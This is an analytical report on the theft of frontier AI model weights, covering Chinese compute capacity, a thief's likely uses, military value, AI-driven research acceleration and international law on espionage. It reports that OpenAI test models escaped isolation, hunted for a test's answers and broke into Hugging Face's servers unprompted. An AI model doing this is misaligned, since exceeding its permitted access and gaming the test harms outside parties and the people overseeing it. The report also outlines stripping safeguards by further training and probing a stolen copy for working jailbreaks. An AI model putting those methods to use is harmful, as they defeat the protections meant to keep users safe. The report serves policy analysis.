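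The most detailed recent comparison of individual sites is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, which together are about as fast as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

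An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 81,000 of them could hold about 2,500 copies of the model in the example. Colossus 2, with 14 times the capacity, could hold about 35,000. These numbers are rough because, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, the H100 comparison is based on a chip's peak calculating speed, not its memory. Huawei's worst shortage is of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei to put into chips in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028.

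Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, with its flagship chip about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, which comes to roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute. They think Huawei will probably stay about four years behind until 2030.

But Horinger is only one of China's sites. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that Horinger had used only 11 percent of that stock by August. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans a cluster of at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips, also in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Somala and Bye rate each chip of the new generation at about half an H100, so the cluster would have roughly as much computing power as Horinger.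 A government that made a stolen model a national priority could gather enough hardware to run many thousands of copies.

A Chinese thief would have to divert the chips from other users. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips globally because it cannot make enough for Chinese customers. Moonshot owned K3's weights and knew how to run them, but in July 2026, three days after announcing the model, it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions for lack of compute, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.

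The compute gap would not stop a thief from running a first copy, which in the example would occupy 32 of Horinger's 113,000 chips. Even 300 copies, plenty for an intelligence service, would take less than a tenth of the site. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that American controls on chip exports restrict China's ability to run models far less than its ability to train them. A thief would benefit from that difference, because the owner has already trained the model. But the same article argues that progress in AI increasingly depends on the compute available for running models. If so, the owner would keep an advantage after the theft, because its larger stock of chips could run the same model on many more tasks.

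### What does not come with the file

Stealing the weights does not give a thief the recipe for making them, which includes the choice and order of the training data, the methods for rewarding good answers, and the results of failed experiments. Banerjee, in a post he describes as hastily written, thinks weights reveal little beyond the architecture. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, likewise grades a company's protection of its weights separately from that of its "algorithmic secrets", so a company could lose one and keep the other.

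Banerjee allows an exception for a model trained on its company's internal documents, since the thief could ask the model about them. A reader who replied to the post doubted that current models contain such information. The exception would matter most for a model trained to help the company's own researchers, which is also the model a thief would most want to steal.

Stealing the weights doesn't give the thief the staff's know-how either. Soviet physicists came to understand the bomb by redoing much of the work behind the stolen design. Someone who only runs a stolen model learns how to use it, and is not much closer to being able to build one. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage, which may be true of what the thief's best model can do on the day it starts running. But the owner would still have its staff, its chips and a half-finished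 successor, and the thief would have to steal again or catch up by research.

### Which uses could start at once

Stolen weights are quickest to use when the thief only wants to run the model in private. If he also has the code to run it, he could start within days. A foreign government can often buy access to a released model through a front company, but the developer can monitor its queries and close the account. The developer could do neither if the government ran its own copy. Bengio and colleagues note that thieves would also be free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures on developers.

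Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by offering a stolen model to the public, because the original company could serve customers more cheaply. The company might also recognise its own model, for instance by entering a secret phrase that it had trained the model to answer in a particular way. A private sale to another government would be safer. Banerjee imagines a price of $100 million or more, although competition from open-weight models could bring it down.

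Removing the safeguards would take slightly longer. Some safeguards are separate programs that check customers' requests, and the thief leaves those behind by running the model elsewhere. Others, as *AI Security Priorities* points out, are in the weights. To remove these, the thief would train the model further on examples in which it complies with requests it used to refuse. This takes some chips and skill, but only a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training, so a competent team could plausibly finish within weeks.

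The thief could begin studying the model for weaknesses as soon as it ran. The owner's service might block someone who sent it a million hostile prompts, but the thief could try them unseen on his own copy and inspect every internal calculation. A prompt that worked against the copy might also work against the original, which customers would still be using. Nobody knows how long it would take to find one.

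Training other models from the stolen one is slower but could suit a state short of chips. Anyone who distils a model without its weights has to buy its answers and hide the purpose, but a thief can generate as many answers as his chips allow. He can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and a new model learns more from these probabilities than from the text alone. A smaller model trained this way would need less memory, so he could run more copies of it. It would probably be less capable than the original, and building it could take months.

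"Usable at once" is most misleading for AI research, the use that could matter most. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, China has fewer chips and steals the weights of a leading model from an American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. The first stolen agents could start writing code and proposing experiments in the week of the theft. Banerjee's hypothetical model, which makes its owner's research five times as fast, would not necessarily do the same for a thief, because the owner gets that speed with its own chips, software and staff. A thief with a fraction of the chips might soon have more good ideas than he could test, and his progress would then depend on how quickly he could run experiments.

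## Would a stolen model give its holder a military advantage?

A state that ran a stolen frontier model in 2026 would find it easier to attack computer networks, because the best models could already discover and exploit flaws in software that nearly every country uses. One theft is much less likely to shift the balance of power, because the owner would still have the model and other developers would soon have something similar. A single theft would be decisive only if AI were speeding up AI research so much that a lead of a few months had become a very large one.

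### What models could do in cyber operations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Without human guidance, the model found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described publicly.

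Anthropic instead gave defenders access to the model so that they could look for flaws in their own software. The defenders were eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It expected other developers, some of them possibly less careful, to reach the same level before long, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first.

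Breaking into a network takes many steps, so an attacker also needs a model that can keep working on a long task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. That was about the longest period METR could measure.

In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking a hard test of hacking ability, with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but by 8 July the models had found a way to reach it. They searched for the test's answers and on 11 July got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens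 of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and announced it, without knowing whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which its staff analysed with AI in hours instead of days. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

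Mythos Preview found flaws in bulk, and the models in the break-in used such flaws against a real company that wasn't expecting them. Neither is much evidence of what a model could do in a war. The intruders copied data rather than disabling anything important, Hugging Face detected them, and a military network might be harder to enter. But these models were not trying to do damage, and a state could have instructed them to.

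### Why a stolen copy is more dangerous than a paid account

OpenAI ran the July test without its usual classifiers, programs that stop customers from using a model for high-risk hacking. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, according to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). A stolen copy would run under much the same conditions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models in general are getting better at complex cyber operations, particularly without safeguards.

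A paying customer has to get past those safeguards, and the developer decides how far to relax them. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer requests blocked. A foreign intelligence service would have to deceive Anthropic to qualify. Anthropic's records might later help investigators establish who carried out an attack, but it would have no such records if the attacker used a stolen copy.

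Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff began to analyse the intrusion, they sent the attackers' commands to commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Hugging Face pointed out that the attacker was not bound by any usage policy. A state with a stolen model would have the same freedom, while its victims might be limited to restricted versions of the model being used against them.

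A model without safeguards might also be hard for the thief to control. OpenAI's models were supposed to solve test problems but instead attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until 20 July, nine days after they got into Hugging Face's servers. An intelligence service would know a stolen model less well than its makers did. If it used the model against an enemy's network, the model might attack a neutral country or expose the operation by behaving conspicuously. Commanders usually want weapons that hit only the target, so a stolen model might be less useful to them than its test scores suggest.

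### What the victim can do with the same model

The victim of the theft still has the model and can use it for defence. If both sides search the same software with the same model, they will find many of the same flaws, and much depends on who finds them first and how quickly the defenders install the fixes. Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced the project, software maintainers had already fixed the flaws described in detail, and Anthropic was withholding the details of many others until fixes were ready.

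A thief would therefore have gained most by copying Mythos Preview shortly before April 2026, when few defenders were using it. Six months later, dozens of organisations had been using it to search their own software for flaws. But defenders cannot fix everything in six months, and an attacker needs only one open route into a system. Anthropic thinks securing the world's computer systems might take years. Many owners are also slow to install fixes, as the spread of the leaked NSA tools showed in 2017.

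A state that stole a model might use it to help its own companies or analyse intelligence, or keep it in reserve, rather than attack with it. A copy would make an attack easier, but the state's leaders would still have to decide that an attack was worth the consequences, as they do with the hacking tools they already own.

Earlier stolen secrets were also useful in attack. Fuchs helped the Soviet Union build a weapon that could destroy cities, and the jet engine that Soviet engineers copied went into fighter aircraft. States that treated those losses as espionage could hardly treat the theft of weights differently merely because weights would help an attacker. They could argue that a model is different because it does part of the attacker's work itself. That makes a stolen model more useful than most stolen secrets, but stealing it is still not an attack.

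### Whether a small lead grows

People who think one theft could be decisive usually argue that a small lead in AI compounds into a large one, because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both are progressing at the pace that was normal before AI helped with research. If AI later makes research five times as fast at both companies, B may still be three months behind, but the gap between their models will have grown from three months of progress at the old pace to 15. If A also has more chips, B will fall more than three months behind.

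This would create a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from reaching a certain level before anyone else. A country whose AI was in effect more than a year ahead might break into its rival's systems almost at will and keep the rival out of its own. If B stole A's model at that point, it would wipe out much of a lead that it could not close by ordinary work. The theft would also be much more valuable than it would have been a year or two earlier, when a three-month lead amounted to only three months of progress.

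All this depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the most detailed evidence comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the extra speed. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

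The estimate is rough, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

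Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In August its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described a figure above two as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

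The amount of research that AI does has grown even faster than the pace of progress. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), puts the share in February at below 1 percent. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task while people supervise, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Claude also did the grading, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figure.

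If research became twice as fast and stayed there, the leader would gain something, but its lead would not snowball as it could if the acceleration compounded. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires a doubling plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. However, METR's evidence shows a faster pace over only a fairly short period, which is too little to establish that each improvement will lead to a larger one.

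Google's experience seems to have been different. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google had automated some of the work, but people were still involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

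These statements can be reconciled. AI could be doing a lot of useful work at Google without speeding up overall progress much, especially if each new improvement is harder to find. The pace might also have changed since Google collected its evidence. But the October report deserves more weight on speed, because it was a formal risk assessment and the head of a laboratory has a reason to make its progress sound impressive.

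Evidence from outside the companies is also mixed. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 analysis, found no clear acceleration in any of seven technical problems with long public records, such as training a small language model quickly and playing chess. It did find one in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. This suggests that AI was speeding up the search for ways into computer systems before it clearly sped up the search for more efficient algorithms.

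Specialists disagreed about the premise well before these figures appeared. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop. Some observers expected AI to automate research fully and capabilities to rise rapidly, while others saw AI as one more software tool for researchers. Anthropic's figures have since weakened the second view, at least as it applies to Anthropic, but have not proved the first.

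When AI makes researchers much faster, overall research speeds up less, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic's own estimate implied a figure closer to 40. This roughly eightfold gap shows that the link between a better research assistant and a better model is poorly understood.

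That link is likely to be weaker for a thief with fewer chips. Suppose that A is 15 months of ordinary progress ahead of B and researches at five times the ordinary pace, while B still researches at the ordinary pace. B then steals A's model. Assume, generously, that the copy immediately brings B level and doubles its research speed. After three months, A has made 15 months of ordinary progress and B has made six, so A is nine months ahead again. Without the theft, A would have been 27 months ahead. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a theft could remove two-thirds of the leader's advantage and still leave the thief behind.

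### How fast a stolen model loses value

The counterargument is that a stolen model's advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up, which the America First Policy Institute estimated takes three months on average. In August 2026, OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and similarly predicted that many other models, including open ones, would soon reach comparable capabilities.

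Mythos Preview shows how quickly a developer can replace even a model it considers too dangerous to release. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and by 6 October was offering its successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted security professionals. A spy who copied Mythos Preview in April would have had an outdated model within six months. The copy would still have worked as well as before, but by then some of its targets would have improved their defences and had a better model to protect them.

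Faster progress makes a stolen model go out of date sooner. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. If AI research keeps accelerating, a theft would be more valuable on the day it happens, but the stolen model should fall behind more quickly unless the thief can use it to keep up.

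The three-month figure probably understates what a thief would gain from an unreleased model. Suppose a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release. A spy who copied it on the first day would be six months ahead of anyone relying on open-weight models. Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it, and Anthropic's own staff must have had it for longer. The delay before release could be longer if a company kept its best model for its own research.

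Even a three-month lead might be enough for some purposes. A state already preparing for war could use the model to search for weaknesses in its enemy's power grid or military communications. What it learned, and any hidden access it gained, could outlast the model's lead. A state that wasn't preparing for war would gain less from those three months, and might do better to wait for an open-weight model than risk being caught.

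### When a theft could give more than parity

A state that steals a model ordinarily catches up with the owner at most, and often stays behind. Both states then have the same model, but the owner still has its staff and chips. Catching up can still matter a great deal, because a leader that had counted on its advantage to deter or defeat a rival would lose that advantage, as the United States lost its atomic monopoly in 1949.

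Superiority is easier to achieve over a third country. A state that stole an American model would not be ahead of the United States, but it might be far ahead of a neighbour that had no comparable model and no access to an American one. That neighbour could then suffer most from the theft, even though nothing was stolen from it.

A thief might also overtake the owner if it had strengths the owner lacked. A rival already close to the frontier might combine the stolen model with its own research, or run it on a larger stock of chips. Nobody outside the two laboratories could easily judge whether the thief had overtaken the owner. Since China is short of chips, an American theft from a Chinese company would fit this case better than the reverse.

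A state that stole the model might be able to use it more freely than the government of the country where it was developed. The private company that owns the model may prohibit its use for certain kinds of attack, and that country's armed forces may require human approval at each step. If the thief accepted more risk, it could get more military use from the same model, but it would also have to tolerate more mistakes.

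Theft is most worrying when the victim depends on the model. If an army used a model to defend its networks, an enemy with a stolen copy could practise misleading the copy and then use the same methods on the original. The army could not do the same in return unless it knew which model the enemy relied on and had a copy of that model too. The theft would therefore give the enemy more than parity, but the advantage would depend on secrecy, because the army could retrain its model or switch to another once it discovered the theft.

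### What one theft would need to shift the balance of power

Several things would all have to be true for a single theft to have a lasting effect on which state is stronger.

- The stolen model would have to be well ahead of anything that the thief could build, buy or download. Mythos Preview may have met this condition in April 2026. A model that anyone can use for a fee has less chance of meeting it.
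- If the thief hoped to win through faster research, the model would have to speed that research up greatly, and each improvement would have to help produce the next. Anthropic's doubling is a serious sign that AI can make research faster, but it is not proof of a runaway process.
- The thief would need enough chips to run thousands of copies, and to carry out experiments as well, if the aim was to overtake the owner.
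- The thief would have to turn the model into military power before it went out of date. Hacking could begin within days, whereas new weapons would still need testing and factories.
- The owner would have to miss the theft or fail to respond in time. An owner who knew about it could hurry to fix vulnerable software, put more chips into the next model and stop relying on the stolen one.

A state could gain an advantage faster, and without compounding, by stealing a model that was exceptionally good at hacking and using it at once, in a war, to disable systems that its enemy could not fight without. This would work only if those systems were vulnerable and hard to repair, and if the thief avoided the mistakes that OpenAI's models made. Such an attack might decide a war that was already close, but it would be less likely to change a long rivalry, because the victim could rebuild its systems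 with the help of the same model.

No public evidence suggests that any model met all the conditions for a lasting shift by late 2026. The condition about research speed could change fastest, and a government that lost a model might find it hard to judge. METR had 11 weeks and the company's cooperation, but its estimate still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. A government deciding how to respond to a theft might have only days, and it would also have to guess how much the thief had gained.

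## Does international law treat weight theft as a hostile act?

International law does not treat silently copying a model as an attack, and governments disagree about whether it is illegal at all. A victim can still call the theft a hostile act, since that is a political label. But the legal classification determines which responses are lawful, and it would affect how other governments judged a harsh response.

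Public debate often fails to distinguish whether a theft is an armed attack, a use of force, a breach of sovereignty, or an unfriendly act that breaks no rule. International law permits different responses to each.

| Classification | Usual test | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | Scale and effects like those of a grave attack with conventional weapons | Defend itself, with force if necessary |
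| Use of force | Scale and effects like those of conventional force | Countermeasures |
| Breach of sovereignty | Disputed: unauthorised access, or harmful effects, or no such rule | Countermeasures |
| Unfriendly but lawful act | No rule broken | Retorsion, such as expulsions or sanctions |

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state may take against another state that has broken the law first. It must not involve force. The victim may always respond with retorsion, which is unfriendly but legal.

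### Armed attack and use of force

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but a state may defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Most governments that have taken a position judge a cyber operation by its "scale and effects". In the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), which collects statements by 15 governments, Australia says it considers whether an attacker could reasonably expect to cause serious or extensive damage, such as deaths, injuries or the destruction of critical infrastructure. In the same collection, the United States says it considers whether the physical consequences resemble those of a bomb or missile. The United States applies the same threshold to force and armed attack, whereas France, Austria and the African Union reserve "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force.

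Secretly copying a model's weights falls well short of these thresholds because it kills nobody, breaks nothing, and leaves the owner's model working. Australia also counts indirect consequences, so a victim could argue that anyone who steals a model good at hacking will probably attack with it. But the thief's government would still have to decide to attack. If it did, the victim's legal options would depend on the damage, regardless of whether the attacker had stolen the model or built it.

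France leaves the most room for a different answer. Its official position, published in *National position of France (2019)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, is that an operation without physical effects could count as force, depending on who carried it out, how far they got, what they intended and what they targeted. One of its examples is penetrating military systems to compromise French defences. If a foreign army copied a model that the French armed forces relied on, so that it could practise misleading the model, France could plausibly call that force. It would be much harder for France to call it force if a state copied a company's general-purpose model to catch up.

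France also accepts that considerable economic damage could make a cyberattack an armed attack. But the example it gives is a failure of critical infrastructure that paralyses large parts of the country, which is not much like a company losing its lead. In 2019 France noted that no state had yet classed a cyberattack on itself as an armed attack.

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI, and concludes that some methods would not count as a use of force. Stealing weights is milder, because it copies a file without corrupting it.

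A victim might want to strike before the thief could use the model. Australia accepts self-defence in advance when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. France requires the attack to be imminent and certain. The African Union thinks the question needs more study and favours a restrictive reading of the Charter. A theft alone would not meet even Australia's test, because having a capable model does not show that a state is committed to using it in an attack. The case for self-defence would be stronger if the victim also had evidence that the thief was preparing for war.

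### The rule on peacetime spying

The best-known statement of the law on cyber espionage is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide by legal experts whom the same Estonian centre brought together. The manual is not binding, but more than 50 states joined meetings to review it before publication. Under its Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage by states does not in itself violate international law, although "the method by which it is carried out might". The manual defines cyber espionage as using cyber capabilities to gather information secretly or under false pretences, so copying weights fits the definition.

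Jensen (2018), a member of the expert group, reports in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that most of the experts thought copying data from abroad broke no rule of international law. A few thought such a theft could be severe enough to be illegal. A government that had a frontier model stolen would naturally take the minority view, but it would have to persuade others how severe a theft must be to break the law.

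The experts were stricter about agents who enter the target country to spy. Most thought that an agent who plugs a USB drive into a government computer there and copies the data breaches that country's sovereignty. The rest thought espionage was an exception.

On the majority's view, the legality of weight theft could depend on the thief's location. A hacker abroad would break no rule, but an intelligence officer who carried a drive into the data centre and copied the same file would breach the host country's sovereignty. An employee who copied it on a foreign government's instructions would probably count as that government's agent. The thief's location is a poor guide to how serious a theft is, because the rule protects territory rather than secrets.

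The weights are a company's trade secret, but this gives the victim little legal help. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, several legal scholars, including the Tallinn experts, see no difference in general international law between economic spying and any other kind. Governments disagree about whether the World Trade Organization's rules on trade secrets cover theft by a foreign state, and it is unclear whether the company could sue. The American objection to stealing secrets for private firms is therefore a policy Washington wants others to follow, not a general legal rule.

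### Three views of sovereignty

If silently copying weights is not a use of force, the main legal question is whether it breaches the victim's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory. Many governments have not stated a position on sovereignty in cyberspace. *Mapping the Position…* counts 27 states that have done so individually, plus the 55 members of the African Union, which did so jointly. Together they make up fewer than half of the world's states.

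The African Union takes the strictest view. Its declaration, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another country is unlawful, however little harm it does. Under this rule, silently copying a model would be illegal. The legal scholar Patrick Terry defends the same position in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024).

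France holds that any state cyberattack on French systems breaches its sovereignty. *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2019), a legal commentary, argues that this covers operations that affect only data, because the French test depends on whether someone penetrated a system, not on what happened next. CCDCOE reports that Iran has taken a similar position.

Austria fits less neatly into this group, though people often place it there. According to CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, Austria thinks that cyber espionage, including industrial espionage against companies, "may" violate sovereignty. Its example is an intrusion into a foreign ministry, which then has to shut down its whole computer system to clean it. Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* points out that if hacking a chip manufacturer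 breaches sovereignty, Austria's statement gives no reason to treat any other unauthorised access differently.

Other governments look for harmful effects. The Tallinn experts listed physical damage, loss of functionality, and interference with work that only a government can do, none of which results from silently copying model weights. Just Security counts Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland among the states that have endorsed this approach. Japan accepts in its *Basic Position of the Government of Japan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) that damaging critical infrastructure or stopping it from working may violate sovereignty, but the document does not discuss espionage.

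If an AI company discovered that intruders had stolen its weights, it might have to take its computers offline for days, like the ministry in Austria's example, and its government could call that a loss of functionality. The thief would reply that the company had switched off its own machines. The example suggests that Austria would side with a ministry, but it is less clear that it would side with a company.

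Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule of international law. The UK Government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) recognises no specific ban on cyber operations beyond the bans on force and on intervention in another state's affairs. Intervention requires coercion, as when one state manipulates another's election. A thief who secretly copies a model is not trying to force any decision on the victim's government, so the British view leaves little basis for calling the theft illegal under international law.

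In its statement in the United Nations compendium, the United States says that remote operations against computers in another country are not always illegal but could be "in certain circumstances", which it does not specify. According to Just Security, the United States, Canada and New Zealand have argued that international law does not regulate pure espionage. China, by contrast, has argued that no state should spy through computer networks or steal important data. If China stole weights, the theft would conflict more clearly with its own stated position than with the American one.

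### Kurosaki's argument

Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, argues that the United States and Britain lack clear legal grounds for objecting when someone copies their AI systems, because both have avoided a strict rule on sovereignty. Such a rule protects a country's computers but also restricts its own spies. Avoiding it leaves the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, free to enter foreign networks, but both countries now have AI systems worth stealing.

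Kurosaki thinks that states' policies already imply that stealing model weights is wrong. The Biden administration cited national security when it created the first export controls on advanced model weights, which the United States rescinded in May 2025. The signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led declaration that Britain and Japan have joined, promise to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". An American executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to prioritize defending AI systems. Kurosaki objects that states assert a right to protection in these documents without establishing which rule of international law a thief would break.

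He also thinks that tests based on damage work poorly for AI. After a theft, the victim's system still works normally, so the victim has no damage to show. He makes a similar argument about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that a model learns hidden, malicious behaviour. The victim might be unable to prove any harm for years. A rule against unauthorised access would apply from the moment of the break-in.

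Kurosaki believes that customary international law, which develops from what states do and accept as legally required, is moving towards such a rule. An obvious objection is that states constantly break into one another's computers. He replies that, according to the International Court of Justice, a violation does not weaken a rule if the violator denies the act instead of claiming a right to commit it. China denied hacking the US government's personnel office, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion.

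That reply works for governments that deny their spying, but not for the United States, Canada and New Zealand, which have openly argued that pure espionage is unregulated. Their position is much closer to the kind of claim that does weaken a rule, and the United States is one of the states whose practice counts most. It seems fairer to say that many states want a ban on unauthorised access than that all states are already bound by one.

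The United States also has more room to avoid this dilemma than Kurosaki suggests. According to its official statement, remote operations are most clearly lawful when they have little or no effect. An American lawyer could argue that losing a frontier model is a serious effect without conceding that every intrusion is illegal. Kurosaki mentions Chircop, a scholar who would require more than trivial harm, and treats export controls on weights as evidence that a government considers their loss serious.

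Britain has less room to make this argument, although it has said that states with different theories can still reach common conclusions about particular cases. If either government made the argument, other countries could use it against American and British spies. Kurosaki wants Washington to stop putting off the choice, whether by revising its own position, agreeing a statement with allies or working through the United Nations, but he doesn't insist that it adopt the strict rule.

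### The comparison with the personnel files

In 2015 hackers took the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected China, but Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks a government could not dismiss the loss of weights so easily. He argues that weights are a capability, not just information about one as the personnel records were, so a state that loses them loses the capability.

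The last step does not follow when the thief only copies the weights, because the owner still has its model and can do everything it could before. The owner loses exclusive use, but none of the legal tests protects a state's lead over its rivals. If the thief deleted or corrupted the original, the owner would lose a capability, and the tests based on harmful effects could apply.

Kurosaki is right that stealing a model gives the thief a capability that personnel files cannot. But the files may stay useful longer, because a person's family, debts and foreign contacts can matter to a spy throughout that person's career.

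The theft of weights therefore gives more reason for alarm than the theft of the personnel files did, but the legal case against it is not clearly stronger. Kurosaki's main argument still holds after this correction. Even if the owner loses only its exclusive use of the model, its government can respond with normally illegal measures only if the thief has broken a rule of international law.

### What the victim could lawfully do

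The United States answered SolarWinds with retorsion, which does not require the act it answers to have been illegal. The gap in the American legal position therefore matters little until the United States wants to go beyond retorsion. Kurosaki objects that sanctions and indictments punish the thief without protecting the asset. He adds that when allies impose sanctions, each acts under its own laws, which does not amount to a joint finding that the theft was illegal. A stronger collective response would need such a finding.

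A victim state that takes countermeasures must direct them at the state responsible, keep them proportionate to the injury, and use them to make that state obey the law rather than to punish it. The victim must normally first demand that the other state stop, although the United States makes an exception for urgent cases and Britain makes one for cases where a warning would expose secret capabilities.

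These conditions are hard to apply to weight theft, because the copying may be over within hours. The United States says that countermeasures must end once the illegal act has ceased. But Australia, Austria and Japan also allow a state to use them to obtain reparation, which for a stolen file would most obviously mean deleting every copy.

The victim might hack into the thief's computers and delete the stolen copies. If the theft was illegal, this might be a lawful countermeasure. Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, but Jensen reports that the Tallinn experts did not think this ruled out deleting data. Bombing the data centre would be a use of force and therefore illegal. Remote deletion might not remove every copy, since the thief could easily have kept one offline.

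A view of sovereignty that makes it easier to call the theft illegal can also make it harder to respond. The African Union would call the theft illegal, but it reserves its position on whether countermeasures are lawful and denies that a state may enforce the law on another's territory in response to a cyber operation. Britain might struggle to call the theft illegal, but it could argue that no rule stopped it from entering the thief's computers and deleting the files, as long as it used neither force nor coercion. The thief would no doubt call the deletion coercive. Even so, the British position may weaken Britain's complaint more than its response, which makes the trap less serious than it looks.

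A government could also set a trap for the thief. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a state could lawfully leave out a tempting file containing malware that runs on the intruder's own system after he steals it. A fake set of weights could be the bait, as doctored chips were for Line X.

Allies could offer only limited help. France says only the victim state may take countermeasures, and most of the Tallinn experts agreed. Estonia thinks other states may take them too, according to Just Security. Austria allows this only when the offender has violated an obligation to the whole international community, such as the ban on genocide. Copying a company's model is very unlikely to qualify.

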